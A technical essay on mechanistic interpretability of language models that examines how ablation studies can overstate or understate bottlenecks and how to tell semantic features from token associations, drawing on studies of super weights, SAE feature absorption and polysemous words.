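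Evidence for an abstract concept also tends to be spread across many positions. In a harmful request, for example, if someone removes a feature that detects "poison", later attention can still collect "without anyone noticing" from elsewhere in the request. A single early feature would be a bottleneck only if it represented the final judgement at a position that all later layers depend on, or responded to every kind of evidence wherever it occurred.

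A narrow test could still make such a feature seem to exist. If every harmful request in a dataset mentioned poison, removing the early representation of that word might make the model treat all of them as harmless. But the model would only have lost access to that word, and testing it on a request about explosives would show that it could still recognise harm.

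## When does an ablation overstate or understate a bottleneck?

Even with well-chosen prompts, an ablation can mislead about how much a concept depends on a feature. Some early MLP components support almost everything the model does, so removing one destroys the concept of a penguin along with almost every other concept. A feature may also carry a concept but have little effect when ablated, because later layers can get the concept elsewhere.

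### Components that every prediction depends on

Llama-7B completes "Summer is hot. Winter is" with "cold" with 81.4% probability. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of the model's billions of weights to zero, and the top prediction became "the", at 9.0%. Someone who tested only this prompt might wrongly conclude that the weight carries the concept of cold.

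Removing this one weight damages nearly everything the model does. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks falls from 70% to 35%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, rises from 5.7 to 1,211. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights only lowers accuracy to 69%. Without the weight, the model gives far more probability to punctuation and function words, making a comma about ten times as likely. "Cold" disappears because it is a content word.

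Yu and colleagues call such a number a super weight. This one connects neuron 7003 in layer 2 (counting from zero) to a single entry of the residual stream. It is part of the vector that the neuron writes, so ablating the neuron would remove it too.

The super weight multiplies an already large activation, producing an enormous value that stays in the stream through most later layers. Sun, Chen and colleagues had described these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). In Llama 2-7B, the largest is about 2,000, which is about 10,000 times the median. The values hardly vary with the text, and they occur at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Later attention layers attend mostly to those tokens. The super weight that Yu and colleagues found in Llama 2-7B writes to one of the two stream entries where Sun and colleagues found massive activations.

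When Sun and colleagues set these activations to zero, perplexity became infinite and accuracy fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values changed almost nothing. Since the activations can be held constant without harm, they don't carry information to later layers about whether the text is about penguins. Mean ablation therefore shows that zero ablation overstated their role as a bottleneck for that concept.

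If a neuron creates a massive activation, replacing its activation with its average over all positions would give the wrong value almost everywhere, because the neuron fires far more strongly at the first token than elsewhere. It is safer to leave the first token alone and ablate only where the concept occurs. In Llama 3 8B, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed only the first MLP's output at the beginning-of-sequence token. This eliminated the usual concentration of attention on that token at every layer. Ablating the whole first MLP would have the same side effect, even though that token contains none of the text's words.

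*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that zeroing massive activations ruined some models and barely affected others, such as Falcon-2-11B, with no clear indicator of which models would fail. In models that route each token to a few of many parallel MLPs, called experts, a handful of experts can be similarly important. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* found that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made its output repetitive and uninformative.

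Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, reproduced the collapse in all five models where they used the locations given by Yu and colleagues. They saw no effect in five other models and conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. But in those models they removed the largest weights, and Yu and colleagues had already found that doing so is mostly harmless. The null results therefore show that size is a poor way to find super weights, but are little evidence of whether these models have any.

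Two of their other results help test concept claims. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 text samples, whereas a "penguin" feature should respond mainly to penguins. In OLMo-7B, removing the super weights raised perplexity more than 4,000-fold but lowered accuracy on multiple-choice science questions only from 73% to 61%. A short quiz on unrelated topics could therefore miss severe general damage that perplexity would reveal.

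### Values outside the model's normal range

The way Llama models normalise the stream may explain part of the damage from zeroing a massive activation. Before each attention layer and MLP, they divide the stream vector by the root mean square of its entries:

$$\mathrm{rms}(z) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i^2}$$

Suppose a vector of 4,096 entries contains the two largest massive activations in Llama 2-7B, which average about 2,557 and −1,507. The RMSNorm divisor is then about 46. Most other entries are smaller than 1 in magnitude, so removing these two would make the divisor far smaller, and the next layer would receive the rest of the vector at many times its usual scale. The model wasn't trained on such inputs, so its behavior on them is poor evidence about the information the ablated values carried.

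Ablation can even change the measured quantity in the opposite direction from the one expected. In work on Geometric Evolution Maps, Henry removed concept directions from the residual stream and measured how well the last layer still separated texts with and without the concept. Separation increased for 12 of 17 concepts in GPT-2 Small and 10 in GPT-2 Medium, but for none in the other 27 models. Henry has no explanation for the increases. Treating them as evidence that the directions were unimportant would be a mistake.

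Changing the activation in small steps can show whether an ablation overstates a bottleneck. If the model still answers questions about penguins at every value the neuron takes on real text and fails only outside that range, the failure shows how the model reacts to extreme values, not that it needs the neuron. Resample ablation also helps because it uses values from real text, though a value that is normal for one text can still be unusual alongside the other activations in another.

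### Searching for the largest effect

Testing many neurons and reporting only the one with the largest measured effect can overstate a bottleneck. Suppose none of the roughly 530,000 MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-7B affects a concept, and each measured effect is random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest will typically be nearly 5. That neuron will look remarkable, but its expected effect on new prompts is zero. Searching also exaggerates real effects, because the selected neuron is likely to be one whose error happened to increase its measured effect.

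The same problem arises when researchers try several analyses. Henry tested whether one way of choosing a layer was better than another, using eight combinations of rules for excluding models and averaging results. One combination gave a p-value of 0.037, but Henry rightly doesn't claim an effect. Even if there were no difference, eight independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a third of the time. These tests weren't independent, so the chance here is probably lower.

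The standard remedy is to choose the feature, layer and strength of the intervention on one set of prompts and measure the effect on held-out prompts, which should differ in wording as well as in names. A held-out test would have been useful for entity cells, where Yona and colleagues chose the best of nine injection strengths for each entity.

Testing on held-out prompts only protects against interventions that work by chance. A search can still find an intervention that reliably controls the output through a component the model doesn't normally use for the task. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) tested their interventions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and the effect persisted. They found an even stronger direction after replacing an MLP's weights with random numbers. Random weights have learned nothing about the task,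 so a successful search doesn't show that the trained MLP had learned anything about it.

### Patching along a dormant direction

Makelov and colleagues explain how this happens with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

Only $h_3$ carries the signal. $h_1$ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0.

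We now run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in activations from a run on $x = 5$, but only along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The runs differ along this direction because of $h_1$, but the patch spreads that difference equally over $h_1$ and $h_2$, which turns $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the patch had copied the signal, although $h_3$ hasn't changed.

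A real MLP has many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 Small, $W_{\text{out}}$ maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in activation space have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues used sentences in which the model must name the person who receives a gift, and patched between versions with the two names in opposite orders. They searched for the direction that best reversed the model's preference for one name over the other, once in the neuron activations of the layer 8 MLP and once in the residual stream after it. The table shows how much of the preference each patch removed. Values above 100% mean that the average preference reversed.

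| Patch | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The last row is the most useful control. If the MLP normally carried the order of the names, patching all of it should work roughly as well as patching one direction within it. Instead, patching the whole MLP slightly increased the model's preference for the right name. The residual-stream direction passes both checks.

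Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that $h_3$, the true carrier in the tiny network, would also fail the check in the table's second row. Part of the $h_3$ direction has no effect on the output when combined with an opposing change in $h_2$, and removing that part leaves only 20% of the patch's effect. With the inputs above, the output would be 1.8 instead of 5. They also note that the MLP patches made GPT-2 choose the other name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure.

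Wu and colleagues are right that losing the effect in the second row doesn't prove that a direction is dormant. But the result of patching the whole MLP doesn't depend on how one divides the direction. The MLP could still contain two signals about the order of the names that normally cancel, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge. This makes little difference to a bottleneck claim, because if the signals cancel, the information isn't reaching later layers through that MLP.

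Although layer 8 is not early in a 12-layer model, any MLP with more neurons than residual stream dimensions has directions that don't affect its output. Studies that search for weighted groups of neurons should therefore patch the whole MLP as well. The argument may also explain why, as Hase and colleagues found, one can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues showed that these edits are often close to an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention does almost nothing without its disconnected part.

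### Self-repair, erasure and redundant copies

An ablation that changes nothing is also ambiguous. McGrath and colleagues distinguish two explanations with a simple model in which the output is $x + f$, where $x$ is the feature's contribution ($u$ in a normal run) and $f$ is the response of later components. In self-repair, these components supply $u$ only when the feature is missing, while in erasure they always cancel the feature's contribution.

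| | Normal run | Feature set to zero | Feature set to zero, $f$ frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | $u + 0 = u$ | $0 + u = u$ | $0 + 0 = 0$ |
| Erasure | $u - u = 0$ | $0 + 0 = 0$ | $0 - u = -u$ |

Ablating a feature can leave the output unchanged either because later components compensate for its loss (self-repair) or because they were already cancelling its effect. In both cases, ablating the feature with later components frozen lowers the output by the same amount, $u$. A large effect with freezing and none without it therefore doesn't establish self-repair unless one also checks what the later components were doing before the ablation. If they were cancelling the feature, it never influenced the output by this route. McGrath and colleagues report that both patterns describe real language models surprisingly well.

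Self-repair makes an ordinary ablation understate how much the model normally uses a feature, but a feature that the model can replace still isn't a bottleneck. For example, *Interpretability in the Wild* found backup attention heads in GPT-2 Small that act somewhat like the heads that normally copy the right name.

Redundant copies, unlike backups, are active all along, so freezing later layers won't necessarily reveal them, but ablating the copies together will. Ablating a large enough set of features will damage any concept, though, so the effect should be compared with that of ablating other sets of the same size that are about equally active on the same texts.

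### Concepts that an ablation leaves in place

An ablation can also miss its target. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a clear example with SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They prompted the model for the first letter of a word and scored it by the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the others. They chose this task because they could check the answer for every token.

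One latent in layer 3 appears to represent "starts with S". It fires on "snake", "soggy" and "steam", but not on "short". Ablating it on "short" would therefore do nothing, even though the model can identify the word's first letter. A different latent fires on "short" and its variants, and ablating that one greatly reduced the score for S.

The reason is that the "short" latent writes some of the "starts with S" direction along with everything else about the word. Chanin and colleagues estimated that direction separately with a probe. The "short" latent's cosine similarity with it was only 0.12, compared with 0.52 for the main latent, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the direction ($5 \times 0.12 = 0.60$) as the main latent normally does. When they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent and ablated only what was left,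 the effect disappeared.

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It probably happens because SAEs are penalised during training for using many latents, and a single latent for "short" can represent both the word and its first letter. If the same happened with birds, a "bird" latent might not activate on "penguin" because the "penguin" latent already included the bird direction. Ablating the "bird" latent would then make the concept of a bird seem unimportant to the model's answers about penguins. Ablating the "penguin" latent would remove the bird direction along with what is specific to penguins.

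Absorption was more common in SAEs that were wider or had fewer active latents, but there was no obvious trend across the layers tested. It may be more or less common for categories like birds, since first letters are an unusual kind of concept. Still, it makes sense to both ablate latents and remove the concept's direction from the whole residual stream.

That method works only if the direction is accurate. For Gemma 2 2B, Henry reports that two halves of the same set of texts gave noticeably different concept directions. A probe separated the texts as well after the ablation (AUC 0.95) as before it (0.948), so the ablation had removed almost nothing. In GPT-2, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.64. Training a fresh probe after the ablation is a simple way to check whether it worked. If the probe can still detect the concept, the ablation failed to remove it, and the model performing well afterwards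 isn't evidence that it doesn't need the concept.

### Early and late ablations

A model has more layers left to rebuild a concept after an early ablation than after a late one, so late features tend to look more important. Henry's work shows how much this can distort a comparison.

Henry proposed that the best site to ablate a concept is just after its direction in the residual stream has finished changing. Most concepts had several such sites at different depths. In 341 of 493 combinations of concept and model, ablating the direction at these sites reduced the concept's separation at the last layer more than ablating it where separation peaked. But the proposed sites are never shallower than the peaks, which gives them an advantage in this comparison.

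Henry therefore compared the proposed sites with other layers. The first comparison was unfair because it ablated an average of 2.57 sites but only one control layer, matched to the shallowest site. The proposed sites won 94.5% of the time, by an average of 41.9 percentage points. In a second comparison, every site had its own control layer at a similar depth, and the win rate fell to 53.3%, which is indistinguishable from chance. Most of the sites' apparent advantage came from their depth and the number of layers ablated.

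Joint ablation gave mixed results when Henry tried every combination of sites in three models, although it could be expected to avoid the problem because it leaves the concept fewer places to survive.

| Model | Concepts with several sites | Deepest site was the best single site | All sites together beat the best single site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 11 | 0 |
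| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 14 | 13 |

In the first two models, removing the concept everywhere suppressed it less than removing it only at the best site. This may be because Henry estimated every direction in the intact model. An early ablation changes the vectors that reach later sites, so the directions estimated for those sites may no longer fit. Henry hasn't yet tested this by re-estimating each direction after the previous ablation. Until then, a joint ablation that suppresses the concept less than expected is weak evidence that the concept has another route to the output.

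These experiments removed directions from the whole residual stream rather than from an MLP, but the problem of depth also applies to early MLP features. If removing a feature eliminates a concept, this is stronger evidence of a bottleneck for an early feature than for a late one, because more layers could have rebuilt the concept.

### Controls for a bottleneck claim

Suppose someone claims that a neuron in an early MLP is a bottleneck for "penguin". The table lists the tests the claim should pass.

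| Control | What to do | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Matched random features | Ablate other neurons in the same layer that are about as active on "penguin" and write vectors of similar size | Many of them do similar damage |
| Unrelated concepts | Ask about parrots, Paris and prime numbers after the ablation | These answers get worse too |
| General loss | Measure perplexity on ordinary text that doesn't mention penguins | Perplexity rises substantially |
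| Several kinds of ablation | Use zero, the neuron's average at comparable positions, and its values on texts about other birds | Only zero or an extreme value has an effect |
| Joint ablation | Ablate the neuron with its likely substitutes, and compare with matched groups of the same size | The neuron has little effect alone but a large one together with the others |
| Held-out prompts | Fix the neuron and the method in advance, then test new questions in new wording | The effect shrinks or disappears |

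The matching in the first row matters because most randomly chosen neurons or latents are nearly inactive on "penguin". If the candidate came from a search, the researcher should run the same search for a made-up concept or on a model with scrambled weights, and compare the best result from each search.

After a failure on the joint-ablation test, the group may still be a bottleneck, so it should go through the other five tests as a group.

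## How can one tell meaning from token association?

An early neuron could pass every control for a "penguin" bottleneck and still respond only to the tokens "pengu" and "ins". If all the test prompts name the bird, ablation gives the same result whether the neuron detects the concept or the name. Distinguishing the two requires texts that describe the bird without naming it, or that use the name for something else.

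### What each reading predicts

If a feature responds to token associations, its activation depends on which tokens are present, regardless of their meaning in context. If it responds to meaning, its activation stays the same when the text is paraphrased and changes when the same wording has a different meaning. The table applies this test to some candidate features.

| Test | Example | If the feature is semantic | If it responds to tokens |
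|---|---|---|---|
| One word in two senses | "Paris" as a person's name, for a feature about the city | Weak response | Strong response |
| One meaning in different words | "the city where the Louvre stands" | Strong response by the end of the phrase | Weak response |
| Another language | "Paris" in Russian script | Strong response | Weak response, unless the embeddings are similar |
| Tokens held out when the feature was chosen | "Toulouse", for a French-city feature found with "Paris" and "Lyon" | Strong response | Weak response, unless the embeddings are similar |
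| Trigger tokens in unrelated text | "therefore" inserted in a shopping list, for a reasoning feature | Weak response | Strong response |

A feature can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a feature that fires on the name of every French city would pass a test that uses "Toulouse" but fail one that uses the Louvre.

### "Paris" and "capital"

Suppose a feature has these invented activations:

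| | Sense related to a place | Other sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 4.0 (the city) | 3.6 (a person) | 3.8 |
| "capital" | 0.4 (of a country) | 0.0 (money) | 0.2 |
| Average | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The total variance, measured as the sum of squared distances from the overall average, is

$$(4.0-2)^2 + (3.6-2)^2 + (0.4-2)^2 + (0.0-2)^2 = 13.12$$

If we replace each activation with the average for its token, the sum is

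$$2\,(3.8-2)^2 + 2\,(0.2-2)^2 = 12.96$$

Token identity therefore explains 12.96 of the 13.12 units, or 98.8%. Word sense explains the remaining 0.16, since a place-related sense adds 0.4 for both words.

Yet the feature's top examples would all suggest "French city", because ordinary text mentions the city far more often than people called Paris, and the city also scores slightly higher. Comparing only the city with money would give 4.0 against 0.0, which fits either reading. The person and the capital of a country are the informative cases, because the token and the sense imply different scores for them.

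Despite the 98.8%, the model could still use the other 1.2%. A later neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(f - 3.6)$ from the feature's activation $f$ would fire on the city and nothing else in the table. One could test this by lowering the feature from 4.0 to 3.6 in texts about the city and seeing whether the model's answers change.

### One word in two senses

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, ran a comparison of this kind on real MLP neurons. They took 407 nouns and verbs from a corpus in which people had labelled the sense of each word, and compared a layer's activations at those words in pairs of sentences. If $M$ is the average similarity of the activations, their ratio is

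$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word, different sense}} - M_{\text{different word, same sense}}}{M_{\text{same word, same sense}} - M_{\text{different word, different sense}}}$$

A positive ratio means sharing a word makes the activations more alike than sharing a meaning does. The ratio was positive at every layer of the nine models tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In GPT-2, it fell with depth from 0.74 to 0.29.

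The ratio for the raw token embeddings was between 0.71 and 0.88. A word's embedding is the same whatever the word means in context, so this ratio is below 1 only because synonyms tend to have similar embeddings. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the MLPs don't just inherit their preference for word form from the embeddings. By their criterion, the MLP ratio would have to exceed the embedding ratio, but GPT-2's highest MLP ratio, 0.74, is at the low end of the embedding range. A more natural reading is that GPT-2's first layers have roughly the same preference for word form as the embeddings, and later layers gradually weaken it.

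Fewer than 1% of neurons strongly separated two senses of a word, with average activations for the two senses differing by more than two standard deviations. A probe identified the sense with 91% accuracy using the strongly selective neurons, but it still reached 69% using a group of randomly chosen ones. Information about the sense is evidently spread over many neurons that don't separate the senses well individually.

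Mean ablation of the selective neurons gave mixed results. Ablating the neurons selective for one sense raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Ablating the neurons selective for the other sense raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with their own sense and lowered it by 0.10 on the rest. The 0.55 increase is not strong evidence of an effect, because ablating random neurons changed perplexity by as much as 0.64, though that change was a decrease.

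SAEs don't solve the problem. For ambiguous words, 18–36% of the active latents responded about equally to both senses. One latent in GPT-2 did so for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "win", although its automatic label describes adjectives and adverbs of sound or scale. This latent fires on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can't identify any particular word, and Ait Hou and Hwa's conclusion that it encodes word form seems wrong. A feature associated with a token should respond to the word regardless of its sense and also stay mostly inactive on other words.

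In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used a simpler test on GPT-2 Small. They collected 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space", which has the same meaning in half of the pairs. For each sentence, they found the most active SAE latent at the shared word. Different senses more often had different top latents in deeper layers, and SAEs trained on attention outputs separated them better than SAEs trained on MLP outputs or the residual stream. This is plausible because attention brings information from the disambiguating words to that position. An SAE whose top latent changed with every sentence would also separate every pair of senses, so the test is informative only together with the pairs that share a meaning, where the top latent should stay the same.

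Distance between vectors is also an imperfect measure. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) followed ambiguous words through three models. The distance between a word's vectors in its two contexts grew through the early and middle layers and then partly shrank, even though the models still distinguished the senses. A small distance in a late layer therefore doesn't mean that the model has confused the two senses.

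### One meaning in different words

The opposite test keeps the meaning and changes the words. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but means something else. For example, "The dog chased the cat" could be paired with the paraphrase "The cat fled from the pursuing dog" and the distractor "The cat chased the dog". A layer succeeds if its representations of the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to that of the distractor. Unrelated random vectors would succeed a third of the time.

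Shared words caused errors at every depth, though fewer in later layers. Early errors are unsurprising when the sentence vector is an average over tokens, because comparing such averages near the input is close to comparing word counts. Models trained specifically to judge similarity of meaning also made these errors. They were almost always correct when the distractor named a different entity but struggled when it changed only an attribute or a relation.

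Rizwan and colleagues also trained probes to identify the current token. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle and partly recovered later. Performance on most of their tests of meaning also dipped in the middle, so the middle layers didn't simply replace information about words with information about meaning.

These results concern whole vectors, so a single feature might still pass in a layer that fails on average. For a "penguin" feature, one could compare "Anna feeds the penguins", "Anna feeds the flightless birds in black and white" and "Anna reads a Penguin paperback". A semantic feature should respond to only the first two. An early feature will probably miss the second, because combining the words of the description takes several attention layers. If ablating the feature also leaves the model's answers about the described birds just as accurate,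 the feature is at most a bottleneck for penguins mentioned by name.

Translation also changes every token but keeps the meaning. As with the entity cell for "Paris", it tests an early feature well only if the translations don't already have similar embeddings.

Testing a feature on held-out tokens may not distinguish meaning from token association. If someone finds a feature by searching for neurons that fire on "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille", the test has to use other names, such as "Toulouse" and "Nice". But the embeddings of French cities are probably similar, so a neuron that responds only to the current token could pass with "Toulouse". "Nice" is a better test because the same spelling can be an adjective at the start of a sentence. A feature that fires on the city but not on the adjective must be using context.

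### Trigger tokens in unrelated text

No single word carries the meaning of a concept such as reasoning, but some words reliably accompany it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAE latents that seem to represent reasoning respond only to such words. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 latents that best separated worked-out solutions from ordinary web text. They then found the tokens on which each latent fired most strongly and inserted a few of them into passages of web text.

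Between 45% and 90% of the latents responded to the inserted tokens. This range includes latents with small effects, and each latent was classified by whichever of several insertion methods had the largest effect, so the range may be somewhat too high. In the models with a breakdown in the main results, 23–66% of latents showed a large effect (a rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations). Even the lower figure is a serious problem for the usual method of finding reasoning features.

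Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the latents that had not responded. Over up to ten rounds, they used a language model to propose what each latent detects and to write two kinds of counterexample: non-reasoning text that should activate the latent, and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. Some latents activated on openings like "Let's break down", and others on the formal style of "We are given". The researchers classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features.

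The zero is less conclusive than it seems. The language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a false positive counted if it reached half of the latent's highest activation on reasoning text. Many useful detectors would fail this search. It would help to know how often a feature that does track a meaning passes the test, such as one that distinguishes Paris the city from Paris the person in nearly all texts. The candidate selection may also have favoured trigger words, because it scored each passage by the latent's single highest activation, so a latent that fires briefly but strongly on "therefore" can score higher than one that is moderately active throughout an argument.

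Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might prefer trigger words. Write an activation on reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a word like "wait", and $g$ is a random vector of about unit length, spread over $k-1$ other directions, that represents the many ways of phrasing a solution. An SAE with a penalty $\lambda$ on total activation shrinks every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. With $a = b = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the word's coefficient shrinks from 2 to 1.5. If the rest is spread over 4 directions, a typical coefficient there is 1 and survives. If it is spread over 100, a typical coefficient is 0.2 and disappears. The SAE then keeps the word and loses nearly everything else.

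This calculation assumes that the dictionary's directions are fixed in advance, but a real SAE learns its directions and might give common kinds of argument latents of their own. Ma and colleagues present the calculation as motivation for their experiments, and it can support little more than that. The experiments covered middle and late layers, where reasoning features seemed most likely. An early latent has less context available and would presumably depend even more on trigger words.

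### Why the strongest examples mislead

Researchers often label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that this can mislead, because different collections of text can each suggest a clear but different label for the same feature. They studied the 768 entries of the vector that BERT's final layer produces for a whole sentence, which they called neurons, though these are not MLP neurons. Entry 221 was highest on Quora for questions about the meaning of songs, on Wikipedia for sentences that begin with the date of a historical event, and in novels for sentences about somebody taking out an object.

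Across four collections of text, each entry had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for single entries, 82% of those for random directions in the same space, and only 14% of sets of randomly drawn sentences. So the patterns are real properties of the sentences, but their existence is no evidence that a direction represents anything in the model.

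Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by geometry. Similar sentences cluster together in the space, and the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to come from a single cluster. Different collections also occupy different regions, so the furthest cluster changes with the collection. Annotator error also contributes. Most of the analysis concerns the final layer, although an informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested the same problem.

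Top examples can also miss part of what activates a feature. An SAE latent in a small one-layer model seemed to fire only on an opening bracket followed by an apostrophe, a single token common in Python code. Researchers treated the MLP as approximately linear, traced the latent's input back to the embeddings and ranked the entire vocabulary by predicted effect. The expected token came first, but the Hindi character "ह" also ranked highly. When they ran the model on that character, the latent fired, though less strongly than on the Python token. The character is probably so rare in English text and code that no list of top examples would have included it.

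Reading the weights suggests triggers that examples miss, but one has to run the model to see which of them are real. For one of the attention heads that feed the same latent, the token "Illustration" came first in the ranking, yet adding it to a few test prompts had no apparent effect.

### Interpretability scores for random networks

Large SAEs have too many latents for people to label, so researchers often have a language model write and test the labels. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to SAEs trained on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 latents per SAE, then used each label to judge whether the latent had fired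 on highlighted tokens in a text.

The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in Pythia 6.9B but were better separated in smaller models. As a control, the study replaced the embedding with fresh noise every time a token appeared, so a token no longer had a consistent vector. Scores then fell to about chance.

A possible explanation is that the control, a random network, still turns each token into a consistent vector, so an SAE can find a latent for "penguin" and a language model can describe that latent accurately. An accurate label therefore shows only that the latent responds to something describable. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs on trained models may still find more than this, but that an average score can't show whether they do.

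They propose measuring how abstract a latent is by how widely its activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. The invented "Paris" feature has 95% of its activation on "Paris", so its entropy is about 0.29. Average entropy rose with depth in trained models, but in random models it was generally lower and didn't rise.

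Entropy is useful for flagging features tied to one token, but it is a poor measure of meaning. The control with noisy embeddings had consistently high entropy because its latents responded to nothing in particular. A feature that fires on "ice", "cold" and "freezer" in every context would score higher than one that fires on "Paris" only when it means the city, although only the second uses context. The measure also relies on top examples, so it shares their weaknesses described above.

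Ma and colleagues used a related measure, the share of a latent's activation that comes from its 30 strongest tokens. In Gemma-3-4B this share was lowest in the middle layers, so their results don't show a steady rise in abstraction towards the output.

### Two depth profiles for semantic features

Two groups studying Gemma 2 2B find semantic features in different layers, but they mean quite different things by "semantic". Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, find them in the middle of the model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, find them mainly in the early and late layers.

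| | Sun, Stolfo and colleagues | Liu and Deng |
|---|---|---|
| Latents studied | Those active on more than 10% of tokens | All latents |
| What counts as semantic | Firing on long stretches of text about the current topic | Weights that point to a group of tokens with similar spellings and embeddings |
| Causal test | Strengthening the latent steers the text towards that topic | Deleting the latent changes the logit of its main token |
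| Location in Gemma | Middle layers | Early and late layers |

The semantic latents of Sun, Stolfo and colleagues come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. One pair in layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers strengthened one side of the pair and had a language model judge which of two topics the continuation favoured. The result was unclear in only 4% of cases when the topics came from the text being continued, but in 71% when they came from other texts. The pair may track which topic is active without representing any particular topic.

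Some of the classified dense latents in early layers track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others fire mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Many latents in the last layers promote next tokens that begin with a certain letter. The classification covers fewer than half of the dense latents, so this pattern across layers could change as researchers explain more of them.

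Liu and Deng classify latents without using any text. They multiply the direction a latent reads by the token embeddings, and the direction it writes by the unembedding matrix. A latent counts as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and its effect is concentrated on few tokens. One group of tokens found this way consists of forms of "trust", and another includes "your" in several languages. In the two Gemma models, about a quarter of latents qualified on average. That share depends on the cutoffs, but moving them barely changed the shape of the depth profile.

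In Gemma, the share was high at both ends of the model and low in the middle. In Llama 3.1-8B, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, latents that recognise an input token were common in the first layers and nearly absent after the first third of the model. Latents that predict an output token were nearly absent at first and made up more than half of the last layer.

Most of the tests above would therefore classify Liu and Deng's early semantic features as token association. Their calculation uses no sentences, so it can't be used to tell whether a latent separates two senses of a word. The "Paris" feature would easily qualify as an early semantic feature. A latent that tracks the current topic probably wouldn't, since it isn't tied to any group of tokens. It also wouldn't count as a semantic feature in the strict sense, because what it stands for changes from text to text.

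So the two profiles are compatible. Latents near the input mostly recognise tokens, those in the middle depend more on context, and those near the output increasingly predict tokens. Ma and colleagues found low concentration on particular tokens in Gemma's middle layers, which also fits this pattern. To check this directly, one could apply both definitions to the same latents and test those latents on words with two senses.

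### Is the difference one of degree?

Meaning and token association may be less opposed than the tests imply. A language model learns about penguins from the tokens that occur near "penguin". If an early neuron fires on that word and writes a vector from which later layers can get fish, ice and the inability to fly, the neuron supplies the meaning even though a token triggers it. The token is usually enough to identify the meaning, since most texts that contain the word are about the bird and few are about the publisher. On this view, word meaning begins as token association, and later layers adjust it to the context.

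Several results favour this view for words. The influence of word form declines gradually in GPT-2 and doesn't disappear. Synonyms have somewhat similar embeddings, so the model has a little of their meaning before the first layer. The representations of a word's different senses also become gradually more distinct over many layers, with no obvious point at which the model switches from words to meanings.

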